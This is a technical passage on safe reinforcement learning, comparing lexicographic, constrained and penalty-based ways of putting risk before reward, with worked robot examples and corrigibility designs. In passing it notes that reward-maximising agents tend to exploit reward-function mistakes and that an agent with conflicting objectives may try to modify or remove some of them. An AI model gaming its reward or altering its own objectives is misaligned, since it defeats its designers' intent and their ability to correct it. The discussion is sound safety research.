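Once learning has converged, the correct reward values of these two actions are 0.9 · 10 = 9 and 0.9 · 20 = 18, so the agent should take the second. With an ordinary maximum, the first would appear to be worth 0.9 · 50 = 45. The agent would take it, then reject action c as too dangerous and get 10 instead of 20. Gábor and colleagues had already warned against this error when they gave the update for their second criterion.

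Even with the restricted maximum, the two tables describe different policies, unlike in Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm. The risk table describes an agent that always takes the safest action, while the reward table describes one that takes the action with the highest reward value within the tolerance. In the example, the risk update uses action a's risk value of 0.010, and the reward update uses action b's reward value of 10. The two actions differ in risk by only 0.002, but this difference can build up when the agent makes many such choices in a row.

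### Five conditions for convergence

Skalse and colleagues proved that the tables converge, and that the agent ends up with a lexicographically optimal policy. That means no policy has a lower risk, and no policy with the same risk has a higher expected reward. The theorem has five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Either every criterion has a discount factor below 1, or every policy is certain to end the episode eventually.
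- The learning rates shrink as in Watkins and Dayan's theorem, which again means trying every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is above 0 but smaller than the gap between the correct values of any two actions in the same state, on every criterion.

Random exploration must also fade away in the limit, because otherwise the agent would never fully follow the policy it has learned.

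The proof handles one criterion at a time, like the argument of Gábor and colleagues. Learning the risk table is an ordinary Q-learning problem, so its entries converge. Eventually they are all accurate enough for the filter to pick out the right actions in every state, and the shortlists stop changing. The reward table may be badly wrong by then, because the agent has been updating it with the wrong shortlists. But the agent is now learning rewards in an ordinary problem restricted to the safest actions, and Q-learning converges from any starting values. With more criteria, the same step repeats for each table in turn.

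Reward cannot affect the risk table, so risk and reward can have different discount factors without the oscillation that could occur with Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted score. A robot that puts risk first chooses the inland route both at the charging station and at the ledge.

Risk can be left undiscounted only if every policy eventually ends the episode. The robot on the loading platform could violate this condition by driving back and forth inland forever. A time limit would restore it, as long as the robot's state includes the time remaining.

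A lexicographic problem also has a simpler kind of solution than a constrained one. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove that a single policy with one fixed action per state is optimal from every starting state. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, as the robot did when its risk limit was 0.05, and it may depend on where the agent starts. The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 for every criterion, so it does not strictly cover the undiscounted probability of safety that the paper uses elsewhere as its top criterion.

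### What about exact ties?

The condition on the tolerance has an odd consequence. Skalse and colleagues write it as

0 < τ < min |q(s, a) − q(s, a′)|,

where q stands for the correct values and the minimum runs over all criteria, all states and all pairs of different actions. If two actions anywhere have exactly the same risk, the minimum is 0 and no positive tolerance can satisfy the condition. Read literally, the theorem would apply only when every state has a single safest action. In such a problem, reward never decides anything, and the second table might as well not exist.

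Skalse and colleagues did not mean to exclude ties, since their supplement discusses two actions with equal correct values. Their proof needs the condition only to ensure that each shortlist eventually contains exactly the actions tied for best. A tolerance smaller than every nonzero gap is enough. The difference between the estimates for two tied actions approaches zero, so it eventually stays below the tolerance, while the difference for two untied actions approaches a gap larger than the tolerance and eventually stays above it. With this correction, the theorem covers the cases the method was designed for.

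The tolerance has to be positive because estimated risks almost never tie exactly, even when the true risks do. Suppose two routes each have a true risk of 0.02, but after some experience the estimates are 0.018 and 0.023. A filter with zero tolerance would drop the second route, however much more reward it offered, even though the next accident might reverse the order of the estimates. The algorithm of Gábor and colleagues is the special case with zero tolerance.

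The tolerance could instead start large and shrink to zero during training. Skalse and colleagues expect this to work in practice if the tolerance shrinks slowly. If it shrinks faster than the difference between the estimates for two tied actions, the filter may exclude one of them forever. They suggest linking the tolerance to how quickly the tables are changing and conjecture that this would give a convergence guarantee, but they did not develop the idea.

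A fixed tolerance is simpler, but it must be smaller than the smallest gap, which nobody knows before training. Skalse and colleagues call this condition "quite strong" for that reason. In the three-action example, the two lowest risks differ by 0.002, so the tolerance of 0.005 violates the condition. The agent therefore settles on b, which is not lexicographically optimal because a is safer.

A tolerance of 0.001 would satisfy the condition there, at least for risk. But the filter would be guaranteed to separate a from b only once both estimates were within 0.0005 of their correct values. Measuring a risk of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.0005 takes nearly 40,000 tries, including about 400 accidents.

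### The weaker guarantee for larger tolerances

If the tolerance is larger than the smallest gap, the policy may take more risk than necessary. The amount of extra risk depends on how often the agent uses the tolerance.

Suppose the robot on the loading platform can turn inland from any tile along the ledge without slipping. The risk value of one more move along the ledge is then only 0.02, because the risk update uses the lowest risk available from the next tile, which is 0. With a tolerance of 0.025, the move passes the filter on every tile. The ledge route brings more reward, so the robot takes all five moves. Its total risk is 0.096, nearly four times the tolerance.

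In general, each choice can add up to τ to the loss. With a discount factor γ, a choice made t steps later counts for γᵗ as much, so the total is at most

τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ / (1 − γ).

Skalse and colleagues give this as a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the lexicographic optimum on its top criterion. It applies in the limit for any positive tolerance, if the theorem's other four conditions hold. The series has no finite sum when γ is 1, so the bound does not cover undiscounted risk. For a task of at most T moves, the same reasoning gives a bound of T · τ. The robot's five moves could therefore add at most 0.125, and they add 0.096.

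The underlying inequality can't be improved in general. Skalse and colleagues show this with a problem that has a single state and two actions, where one action earns τ at every step and the other earns nothing. Always choosing the worse action loses τ at each step, and the losses add up to exactly τ / (1 − γ).

When risk is a probability, this bound soon becomes useless. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. The learned policy's risk is then at most 1 higher than the lowest possible risk, which is true of every policy.

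The large bound is only partly a result of the proof, because the actual risk can far exceed the tolerance. Suppose a machine could stay safe forever, but earns more by repeating an action with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Each time, the action looks only 0.01 worse than the safest alternative, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows it. The machine is certain to have a disaster eventually, and its risk is about 0.50 even when discounted at 0.99. This is half the bound, but far more than a user who chose a tolerance of 0.01 would expect.

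Skalse and colleagues give the same bound for the second criterion, where it limits only how far the reward can fall below the lexicographic optimum. The reward may also exceed that optimum, because a larger tolerance leaves more actions to choose from. The guarantee does not extend to a third criterion, because an action that the tolerance wrongly lets through might be nearly as good on the first two criteria and arbitrarily bad on the third.

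"Safe Q-Learning with Lexicographic Risk Ordering" only sketches the proof of these bounds, and notes that the policy itself might never settle. This could happen if an action lies exactly on the edge of the tolerance, as b would in the three-action example if the tolerance were 0.002. Small fluctuations in the risk estimates would then keep moving b on and off the shortlist, and the target for the reward update would jump between 0.9 and 9.

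### Choosing a tolerance

The tolerance can be chosen by starting from the total loss that the user will accept. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) does this for planning, where the agent already knows the transition probabilities. If the total loss may be at most δ, the tolerance for each choice is set to (1 − γ) · δ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a user who accepts 0.01 of additional risk needs a tolerance of 0.0001.

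That protects against the worst case, in which the agent uses up its tolerance at every step. Most tasks are less extreme, and Wray and colleagues say that users can relax the rule in practice. Tercan and Prabhu consider the resulting tolerances generally too tight to express what a user wants. They object similarly to the method of Skalse and colleagues, whose convergence theorem requires a tolerance so small that the order is effectively strict. Such a tolerance keeps noise from breaking ties, but it does not let a user treat a small difference in risk as unimportant.

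A larger tolerance also gives the agent more freedom to pursue reward, since an agent with only one acceptable action in each state has none. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) call the set of actions that are close enough to the best an "action indifference space". They consider it crucial to keep this set large because the agent must choose from it when pursuing lower-priority goals.

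When the scale of the values is unknown, Skalse and colleagues suggest making the tolerance a percentage of the best value. They used between 0.1 and 5 per cent in their experiments. For risk, the result depends heavily on whether the designer writes the criterion as risk or as the probability of staying safe. In the three-action example, 5 per cent of the lowest risk is 0.0005, so only a remains. If the table instead holds the probability of staying safe, the best value is 0.990 and 5 per cent of it is 0.0495, so b remains too. If the safest action has no risk, any percentage of its risk is 0, which brings back the problem with ties. A tolerance set as a fixed number of percentage points is easier to interpret.

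Even a well-chosen tolerance applies to each decision separately, but users usually care about the risk over the whole run. Suppose a robot can save a lot of time by crossing a busy corridor once, at a risk of 0.005, and its owner would accept a total risk of 0.01. The formula's tolerance of 0.0001 would rule out the crossing, but a tolerance of 0.005 would also allow a hundred more like it, which together would exceed the owner's limit.

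Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, therefore apply the tolerance to the total. Their planner first finds the lowest achievable value of the main cost. It then minimises the second cost while keeping the main cost no higher than that value plus the tolerance. Each step after the first is a constrained problem. They report that filtering actions state by state can give policies arbitrarily worse than the optimum for this version of the problem.

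A small example shows one reason. An agent can reach its goal by either of two paths. The upper path has a main cost of 0 and a second cost of 1, and the lower path has a main cost of 1 and a second cost of 0. With a tolerance of 0.3 on the expected main cost, the best policy takes the lower path 30 per cent of the time, which reduces the expected second cost to 0.7. A filter that compares the two paths directly rejects the lower path because their main costs differ by 1, which is more than the tolerance, so the second cost stays at 1.

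A tolerance on the whole run can require random choices, as in a constrained MDP. The planner of Miura and colleagues also requires the transition probabilities, which Q-learning does not need.

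## When should safety come strictly before reward?

Once an agent estimates risk separately from reward, its designer has to decide how to combine the two. The agent can maximise reward among the options whose risk stays under a limit, as in a constrained MDP. It can maximise reward − λ · risk, where the weight λ is the inverse of Geibel and Wysotzki's ξ. Or it can minimise risk first and use reward only to break ties.

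### One choice under three objectives

In the three-action example, action a has a risk of 0.010 and a reward value of 1, b has 0.012 and 10, and c has 0.20 and 50. The three objectives lead to these choices:

| Objective | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | 0.25 | c |
| Risk limit | 0.015 | b |
| Risk limit | 0.005 | none is allowed |
| Penalty | λ below about 213 | c |
| Penalty | λ between about 213 and 4,500 | b |
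| Penalty | λ above 4,500 | a |
| Strict order | no setting | a |

Under the penalty, the preferred action changes when λ equals the reward gained by switching divided by the risk added. Moving from b to c gains 40 in reward and adds 0.188 in risk, so c scores higher than b as long as λ is below 40 / 0.188, or about 213. Moving from a to b gains only 9 in reward but adds just 0.002 in risk, so b scores higher than a until λ reaches 9 / 0.002 = 4,500. The rows for the limit assume that the agent must choose a single action. If it could randomise, a limit of 0.015 would let it take c about 1.6 per cent of the time and b otherwise.

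With the right setting, either of the other objectives gives the same answer as the order. The agent picks a under a limit of 0.011 or a penalty weight of 5,000. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the three objectives on a path past an unsafe region. A penalty, or a limit above zero, gives a short path through the region, while the order and a limit of zero both give a path around it. So when the agent can avoid all risk, a designer can get the strict order by setting the limit to zero.

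A large enough penalty also works in many problems. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) proves this for agents that should follow norms. If at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight on the norms makes every policy with the highest weighted sum "ethical-optimal". *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy also the one least likely to reach an unsafe state. In one of its examples, the agent heads straight for the unsafe state when the penalty for reaching it is 1, and takes the safe route once the penalty exceeds 2.

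The weight is hard to find in advance. *ROSARL* calculates its penalty from the environment's diameter and controllability, which roughly measure how long a run can take and how much the agent's actions affect where it ends. A learning agent has neither value at the start. The required weight also grows as the difference in risk shrinks. If b had a risk of 0.010001, λ would have to exceed 9 million before the agent chose a.

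*CSPO* (2026) discusses penalties on the amount by which a policy exceeds a limit. If the penalty is smooth, such as the square of the excess, its weight typically has to go to infinity to enforce the limit exactly, because a tiny excess adds almost no penalty. In deep reinforcement learning, however, large weights can make updates noisier and the agent too cautious.

### The case for strict priority

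Skalse and colleagues favour the lexicographic order for designers who want an agent to be as safe as possible but don't know how safe that is. In the three-action example, a designer who guesses a risk limit of 0.005 gets no solution, and one who guesses 0.25 gets an agent that takes twenty times the necessary risk. With the lexicographic order, the designer doesn't have to guess a limit. A designer who does want a limit may still need to minimise risk first to find out which limits are achievable, as Geibel and Wysotzki did with their feed tank.

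A lexicographic order always gives the agent a best action, which can hide the fact that every action is too dangerous. With a fixed limit on risk, the designer would find that no policy meets it and that the machine perhaps should not run at all. Under the lexicographic order, if the safest action had a 30 per cent chance of killing someone, the agent would take it, and the designer would notice only by checking the risk table.

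The other argument is that, under a strict order, no amount of reward can justify extra risk. With λ = 5,000, the three actions score −49, −50 and −950, so the agent picks a. Suppose a mistake in the reward function makes c worth 5,000 instead of 50. The score of c rises to 4,000, and the agent picks it. An agent that follows the strict order still picks a. This matters because an agent that maximises reward will tend to find and exploit such mistakes.

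However, the protection covers only mistakes about reward. If the agent wrongly estimates the risk of c at 0.009, the order makes it choose c, no matter how large the reward for a or b.

### The case against

Refusing b means giving up nine tenths of the available reward to prevent two accidents in a thousand. That may well be right if the accidents are fatal, but the agent would also refuse b if the difference were one accident in a billion. Wray and colleagues call a strict order "too rigid" because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving.

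Reward has little influence in most random environments because exact ties in risk are rare. Suppose every move on the loading platform, even far inland, carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. The inland route of nine moves then has a risk of about nine in a million, and a route of eleven moves about eleven in a million. Only routes of equal length tie, and these also bring equal reward.

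If the robot can stand still without risk, it will take neither route and never deliver anything, because a risk of 0 is lower than nine in a million. In one trial by Skalse and colleagues, the safest learner earned no reward.

Whether doing nothing is safest depends on the task. A car that stops in a motorway lane is in more danger than one that keeps driving, and on Geibel and Wysotzki's slippery grid, even the minimum-risk policy headed for the goals. Putting safety strictly before reward works best in tasks like these, where the danger lasts until the agent finishes, or in tasks where the agent has several ways to avoid risk altogether.

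If a designer also counted an undelivered parcel as an error, it would add as much to the risk value as a crash, and the agent would accept some crashes to deliver more parcels.

### How much does a tolerance help?

A tolerance deals with the most extreme cases. With a tolerance of 0.005, the agent chooses b, and the robot sets off for the shelf despite a risk of nine in a million. Unlike a limit, a tolerance always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, because it is measured from the risk of the safest action available. For the same reason, it doesn't cap the total risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.30, the agent may take one with a risk of 0.305.

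The designer must again choose a number, and the agent can accept a little extra risk for more reward at each decision, which adds up over a long run. The agent's preferences also still jump suddenly, though at a different point. It ignores an extra risk of 0.0049, but no reward can justify an extra risk of 0.0051. This jump can also make learning unstable.

This can make the agent's choices look inconsistent. Suppose that in another state it can choose between a risk of 0.010 with a reward of 1 and a risk of 0.016 with a reward of 100. The agent refuses the second action because it exceeds the tolerance. It gives up 99 in reward to avoid 0.006 in risk, although it accepted 0.002 in risk to gain 9 in reward when it chose b. The action it refused offered more than three times as much extra reward per unit of added risk. No single penalty weight could produce both choices, since choosing b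 requires λ below 4,500 and this refusal requires λ above 16,500. Wray and colleagues prove in general that weighted sums cannot reproduce every policy that their ordering with tolerances allows.

Pairwise preferences can even form a cycle. Take three actions with risks of 0.010, 0.014 and 0.018 and rewards of 1, 10 and 50. With a tolerance of 0.005, the agent prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because the risks in each pair count as tied. But it prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by 0.008. When all three are available, lexicographic Q-learning compares each one with the safest and picks the second. If the first action then becomes unavailable, the agent switches to the third, even though it would not have chosen the first.

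Wray and colleagues also let the order and the tolerance depend on the state. In their example, a semi-autonomous car can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner prioritizes using those roads, with no tolerance. If the driver is alert, it prioritizes travel time but allows some extra time so that the route can include more of those roads. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) develops this idea. It combines a separate policy for each context into one that avoids cycles, since a robot could otherwise shuttle forever between two areas whose priorities send it in opposite directions. The paper assumes that somebody supplies the orders or that the planner can infer them from expert data, and acknowledges that choosing them is partly an ethical decision.

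### The axiom a strict order gives up

Shakerinava and colleagues start from preferences and ask which ones lead to a lexicographic order. Their framework is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic basis in the 1940s. An agent compares lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
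- Transitivity: if it likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, then it likes p at least as much as r.
- Independence: if it prefers q to r, it still prefers q after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number, its utility. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without Continuity the agent still maximises expected utility, but its utility may be a list of numbers, which it compares lexicographically.

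The loading platform shows what Continuity requires. Reaching the shelf in five moves is worth 0.656, reaching it in nine is worth 0.430, and falling is worth 0. An ordinary agent is therefore indifferent between a certain nine-move trip and a gamble with a 66 per cent chance of a five-move trip and a 34 per cent chance of a fall. Shakerinava and colleagues replace this with an axiom they call Safety First. Writing o† for the unsafe outcome, they require that

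ε · o† + (1 − ε) · p ≺ q

for every ε above 0 and all safe lotteries p and q, where ≺ means "is worse than". Any chance of a fall now makes the gamble worse than the nine-move trip. With no chance of a fall, it is better. The preference flips without passing through indifference, so Continuity fails. It still holds among safe outcomes.

From these assumptions they derive a utility with exactly two parts. A safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and an unsafe one has (−1, 0). Averaged over many runs, the first part is minus the risk, and the second is the expected reward with every unsafe run counted as 0. The ledge route has an expected utility of (−0.096, 0.593) and the inland route has (0, 0.430), so the agent goes inland. The robot has been estimating these same two quantities in its risk and reward tables.

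For decisions over time they add an axiom called Memorylessness: past events don't affect how the agent ranks possible futures, except that after a terminal event nothing matters any more. If the rest of a run has utility (u₁, u₂), then putting a non-terminal event with reward r in front of it gives

(u₁, (1 + u₁) · r + γ · u₂).

The first part passes back unchanged, so risk is undiscounted. In the second part, 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so a reward counts less when that probability is lower.

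Lexicographic Q-learning treats a crash as equally bad whatever the robot has already earned. Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel worth 10 and cross a corridor where it crashes 20 per cent of the time, in either order. Ignoring discounting, the ordinary reward table gives 10 for collecting the parcel first and 8 for crossing first. The lexicographic formula gives 8 for both orders.

The paper's theorem on optimal policies also shows that a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always chooses actions with the lexicographically highest values. An agent with this lexicographic objective never needs to randomise, unlike an agent in a constrained MDP, which may need to.

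The difference comes from Independence, which a constrained MDP violates along with Continuity. With a risk limit of 0.05, the robot must prefer the inland route to the ledge route, which has a risk of 0.096. Independence requires this preference to stay the same when each route is mixed half and half with the inland route. Mixing the inland route with itself changes nothing, but mixing the ledge route with it gives a risk of 0.048, which is within the limit, and an expected reward of about 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the inland route alone. The robot therefore prefers the mixture containing the ledge route, which reverses its original preference.

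The theorem does not strictly cover undiscounted risk, but this is not a problem in tasks with a fixed time limit, because one can find the best actions by working backwards from the last step.

The axioms show that absolute priority for safety is a coherent preference and in one respect is tidier than a risk limit. It is also tidier than a tolerance, which leads to circular comparisons that violate Transitivity. The axioms don't show that anyone should have this preference, because Safety First already assumes that the unsafe outcome is infinitely bad. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases "may be less common in practice".

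### Several ranked objectives in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want agents to have several objectives, of which avoiding accidents would be only one. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that each objective can guard against the excesses of the others. For example, an agent that only maximised human happiness might keep people in a comfortable cage, and a separate objective for autonomy would count against that. They add that human moral and legal systems also have many goals, and that even an agent with one broad goal, such as satisfying human preferences, would have to balance several in practice.

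Smith and colleagues list several problems with their own proposal. Adding objectives can exponentially increase the number of ways they combine, which may make the agent harder to predict. The designer has to put the objectives on comparable scales so that one doesn't dominate the rest. An agent whose objectives conflict may have an incentive to modify or remove some of them. An agent with enough cautious objectives might never act, though Smith and colleagues suggest that this could be a good time to ask a human.

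A strict order solves the problem of scale, since the agent never has to weigh objectives at different ranks against each other. It also makes paralysis more likely, because no gain on a lower-ranked objective can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Smith and colleagues prefer a softer rule, in which losses on any objective count for much more than gains of the same size. They report that on a toy problem called BreakableBottles, an agent with this kind of rule found a solution faster than one that first had to reach a safety threshold.

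In the discussion below the essay, a reader asks whether using separate values is just a single objective with a more complicated formula. It largely is if a fixed formula combines the values into one score. The reader still thinks keeping the values separate is useful because people can inspect them and change how the agent combines them while it is running. A respondent notes that a lexicographic order is different because it never adds the values up, but that long orders become unwieldy. The respondent suggests using just two ranks, with safety objectives above performance objectives and trade-offs allowed within each rank.

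*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) ranks five objectives for a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent can act at once, wait for human approval or switch itself off. Its objectives, in order of priority, are to wait for approval, to preserve access to the off switch, to be truthful, to have little impact on the world, and to be useful at its task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and sends only true messages, while pursuing the task within those constraints. If the agent makes errors in learning its objectives or in planning, the bound on its probability of failure grows in proportion to those errors.

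Ties are common in this design because waiting scores +1 and either alternative scores −1, while truthfulness scores +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise. Lower-ranked objectives can then decide between the tied courses of action. The low-impact objective also penalises changes to the agent's own objectives, which addresses one of the worries Smith and colleagues raise.

Although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, it is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. For example, low impact outranks the task only if its weight is more than 2B / |c| times the task's weight, where B is the task reward's maximum absolute value and |c| is the smallest violation the guarantee covers. If B is 1, the ratio must exceed 20 when |c| is 0.1 and 2,000 when |c| is 0.001. Enough task reward could still outweigh a violation smaller than |c|.

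The method therefore depends on keeping the task reward bounded. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly compresses the value an agent places on its own goals, so that every forbidden action scores below the best permitted one. This works well when actions are simply permitted or forbidden. But risk is a probability, and two probabilities can be arbitrarily close, so a designer who uses either weights or a tolerance has to decide which differences in risk are too small to matter.

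## Why can a risk threshold make learning unstable?

A tolerance compares each action with the safest one available, but many users want an absolute limit. They might want the chance of an accident to stay below 1 per cent and not care how far below. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning applies such a limit to each choice of action. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest reward value among those whose risk value is at or below a fixed threshold θ. If no action meets the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest risk value.

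In the three-action example, a threshold gives the same choices as a risk limit except at 0.005, where no action qualifies and the agent falls back on action a.

Risk values depend on the policy the agent follows afterwards, and the threshold helps determine that policy. Under a strict risk-first order, the agent always continues with the safest action, so it can learn the risk table without considering reward. Under a threshold, it often continues with a more dangerous action that still meets the threshold. Its risk values can describe either the safest continuation or the one it will actually choose, and two neural-network versions of the method differ in which they use.

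### Which policy does a risk estimate describe?

In *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Giuseppi and Pietrabissa aim to keep the probability of satisfying a constraint above a given level. They train a separate network for each constraint instead of tuning penalty weights. Each network's update takes the minimum over all next actions, so the network estimates the risk for an agent that does everything it can to avoid a violation from then on. This estimate doesn't depend on the threshold, so a user can change the threshold without retraining the network, but it also doesn't account for which action the agent will actually take next.

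Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, estimate the cost of the policy that the agent currently follows, over the next H steps. In table form, the update for h steps is

J_h(s, a) ← (1 − α) · J_h(s, a) + α · (j + J_{h−1}(s′, a*)),

where j is the cost of the step just taken and a* is the permitted action with the highest reward value in the next state. The one-step value needs only j, and each longer estimate builds on the one before it. Because H is fixed, the sum stays finite without a discount factor. A user can therefore set the limit in plain units, such as two lane changes in ten seconds.

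That was one of the limits in their main experiment, in which a car learned when to change lanes in a traffic simulator. The car was rewarded for staying close to a desired speed, and it also had to avoid unsafe lane changes and keep right when there was room. Kalweit and colleagues trained all the methods on the same 500,000 recorded steps. Their agent was the only one that satisfied every limit at every time step, and it also drove fast. Across 50 settings of the penalty weights, agents trained with penalties either drove fast with many violations or drove slowly with few.

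Another agent learned by ordinary Q-learning and applied the limits only when it chose an action. It never changed lanes in any training run. The agent's reward values included future actions that the limits would rule out, which is the error Gábor and colleagues had warned against.

Applying the limits during learning can also speed it up. On small decision trees, Kalweit and colleagues compared their method with Q-learning that gave an infinite penalty for unsafe states. Their method needed 25 per cent fewer samples when the tree had one distracting branch, and up to 90 per cent fewer when it had ten.

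However, the driving test provides little evidence about learning the probability of a crash. It used a hand-written traffic model to determine which lane changes were safe, and staying in the lane always counted as safe. The agent had to learn a multi-step estimate only for the comfort limit on lane changes.

Kalweit and colleagues also give a convergence theorem for a method that repeatedly evaluates the current policy exactly and then improves it. The theorem sets the threshold to zero, permitting only actions that lead to no violations within the horizon. If the agent looks ahead to the end of the run, it can switch between actions with zero risk under its current policy any number of times without creating risk. Each of these actions leads only to states where the current policy is also free of risk, so the agent will have at least one risk-free action there too. With a threshold above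 zero, small risks can add up when the agent repeats a choice.

### Two states and an endless switch

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a very small problem in which this happens. It has four states in a row: a failure state X, two ordinary states s₁ and s₂, and a goal G. The agent starts in s₁ and can go left, towards X, or right, towards s₂. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. In s₂ it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns to s₁ with probability 0.7. Each move costs 1, the discount factor for reward is 0.95, and the risk threshold is 0.85. (No real machine would have such a high threshold, but it keeps the example small.)

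Going left has the higher reward value, because a quick failure saves moves. If the agent's policy is to go right, the reward value is −1.85 for left and −2.99 for right. If its policy is to go left, the values are −1.59 and −2.37. The agent will therefore go left whenever left passes the threshold.

Suppose the current policy is to go right. The agent fails immediately with probability 0.3, and with probability 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49 it reaches s₂ and returns to s₁, where it faces the same risk again. Its risk ρ therefore satisfies

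ρ = 0.3 + 0.49ρ, which gives ρ = 0.3 / 0.51 ≈ 0.59.

The risk value of left is the risk of going left once and right on every later visit. The agent fails immediately with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21, it slips to s₂ and returns to s₁, where it faces a risk of 0.59. The total risk is 0.7 + 0.21 · 0.59 ≈ 0.82. This is below the threshold, so the agent changes its policy to left.

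The agent now goes left every time it returns to s₁, so its risk satisfies ρ = 0.7 + 0.21ρ, which gives ρ = 0.7 / 0.79 ≈ 0.89. Left no longer meets the threshold, but right does, with a risk value of 0.3 + 0.49 · 0.89 ≈ 0.73. The agent switches back to right, the risk value of left falls to 0.82, and the cycle starts again.

| Current policy | Risk value of left | Risk value of right | Next policy |
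|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Left |
| Left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Right |

The policy never settles when the threshold is anywhere from about 0.824 to just under 0.886. The agent settles on right with a lower threshold and on left with a higher one.

A strict risk-first order would choose right in both rows because right has the lower risk under both policies, at 0.59 against 0.82 and 0.73 against 0.89. The cycle arises because the risk values change with the policy while the threshold stays fixed. Unequal discount factors made Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted score oscillate, but they do not cause this cycle. Without any discounting, left would still have the higher reward value under both policies, at −2.00 against −3.33 and −1.65 against −2.51.

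Learning each action's risk under the safest continuation, as Giuseppi and Pietrabissa do, would prevent the cycle but let the agent exceed the risk limit. The safest continuation is always to go right, so the agent would learn a risk of 0.59 for right and 0.82 for left. Left would meet the limit, and the agent would go left on every visit. The true risk of this policy would be 0.89, above the limit, but the agent's estimate would stay at 0.82.

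Learning becomes unstable because a policy with one fixed action per state can't choose a different action just once. Going right has a risk of only 0.59, so the agent could move left once and stay within the threshold of 0.85. But an agent that adopts left repeats it on every visit to s₁. Lee and colleagues point out that a policy that is optimal in their sense needs a stricter test, in which an action's risk value may not exceed the policy's own risk. If the policy is to go right, the threshold for left would be 0.59, and left would exceed it.

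An agent that could randomize its choices would meet the limit exactly by going left on a little over 80% of visits. Lee and colleagues rule out randomizing because they want a policy that people can explain.

They also warn that the instability is easy to miss. With suitable learning settings, the switching can look like ordinary noise, especially when neural networks replace the tables and nobody expects perfect convergence. They note that *Deep Constrained Q-learning* seems to address a similar problem, but its examples don't reveal the instability.

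### Making a rejection permanent

Lee and colleagues propose a remedy called recursive constraints, which keeps an action excluded once it has failed the test. In the example, left passes at first, so the agent adopts it. Left then fails with a risk of 0.89, and the agent returns to right. When the risk value of left falls back to 0.82, the earlier failure still counts, so the agent stays with right.

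This simple version works only if every risk value is accurate. A learning agent starts with arbitrary estimates, and one bad early guess could exclude a good action forever. Lee and colleagues therefore apply the test over longer and longer horizons. The risk of failing on the next step depends only on the action, so the algorithm can calculate it before it has a policy. It removes the actions whose one-step risk is above the threshold and uses the remaining actions to choose the policy with the highest reward values. It then uses this policy to calculate two-step risks, removes the actions that fail, and continues up to a chosen horizon of N steps. If every action in a state has been removed, the agent takes the least risky one.

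In the two-state example, left has a one-step risk of 0.70. At three steps its risk is 0.847, just under the threshold. At five steps it is 0.878, so the algorithm removes left and the agent goes right from then on. Because the set of permitted actions is finite and can only shrink, it must eventually stop changing.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a grid with a cliff, using the full range of thresholds. On each move, the agent went in its chosen direction with probability 0.5, and otherwise in a random direction. Without recursive constraints, the values had not settled after 50 rounds of updates for a wide range of thresholds around 0.8, and the algorithm estimated that its policy was safe when it wasn't. When they used recursive constraints, with 15 rounds of updates and a horizon of 15 steps, the policies were stable and stayed within the limit.

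The algorithm has to know the transition probabilities, so it is not a form of Q-learning. Lee and colleagues leave a model-free version and a version with neural networks to future work. Their experiment is also small, and the risk limit covers only the next N steps.

The method can also be too cautious. To save computation, it estimates long-horizon risk from the policies it chose for shorter horizons. It had excluded fewer actions when it chose those policies, so they typically take more risk than the final policy. An action may fail the risk threshold because of what an earlier policy would do next, and it then stays excluded even if the final policy would make it safe.

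### Why an agent may never reach the goal

Tercan and Prabhu attribute the problem with thresholds to the Bellman optimality equation, which underlies the Q-learning update. The equation values each action as if the agent will take the best next action. With a threshold, the agent often chooses a next action that is only good enough on the first criterion because that action does better on the second. The values in the first table are therefore based on choices the agent often does not make.

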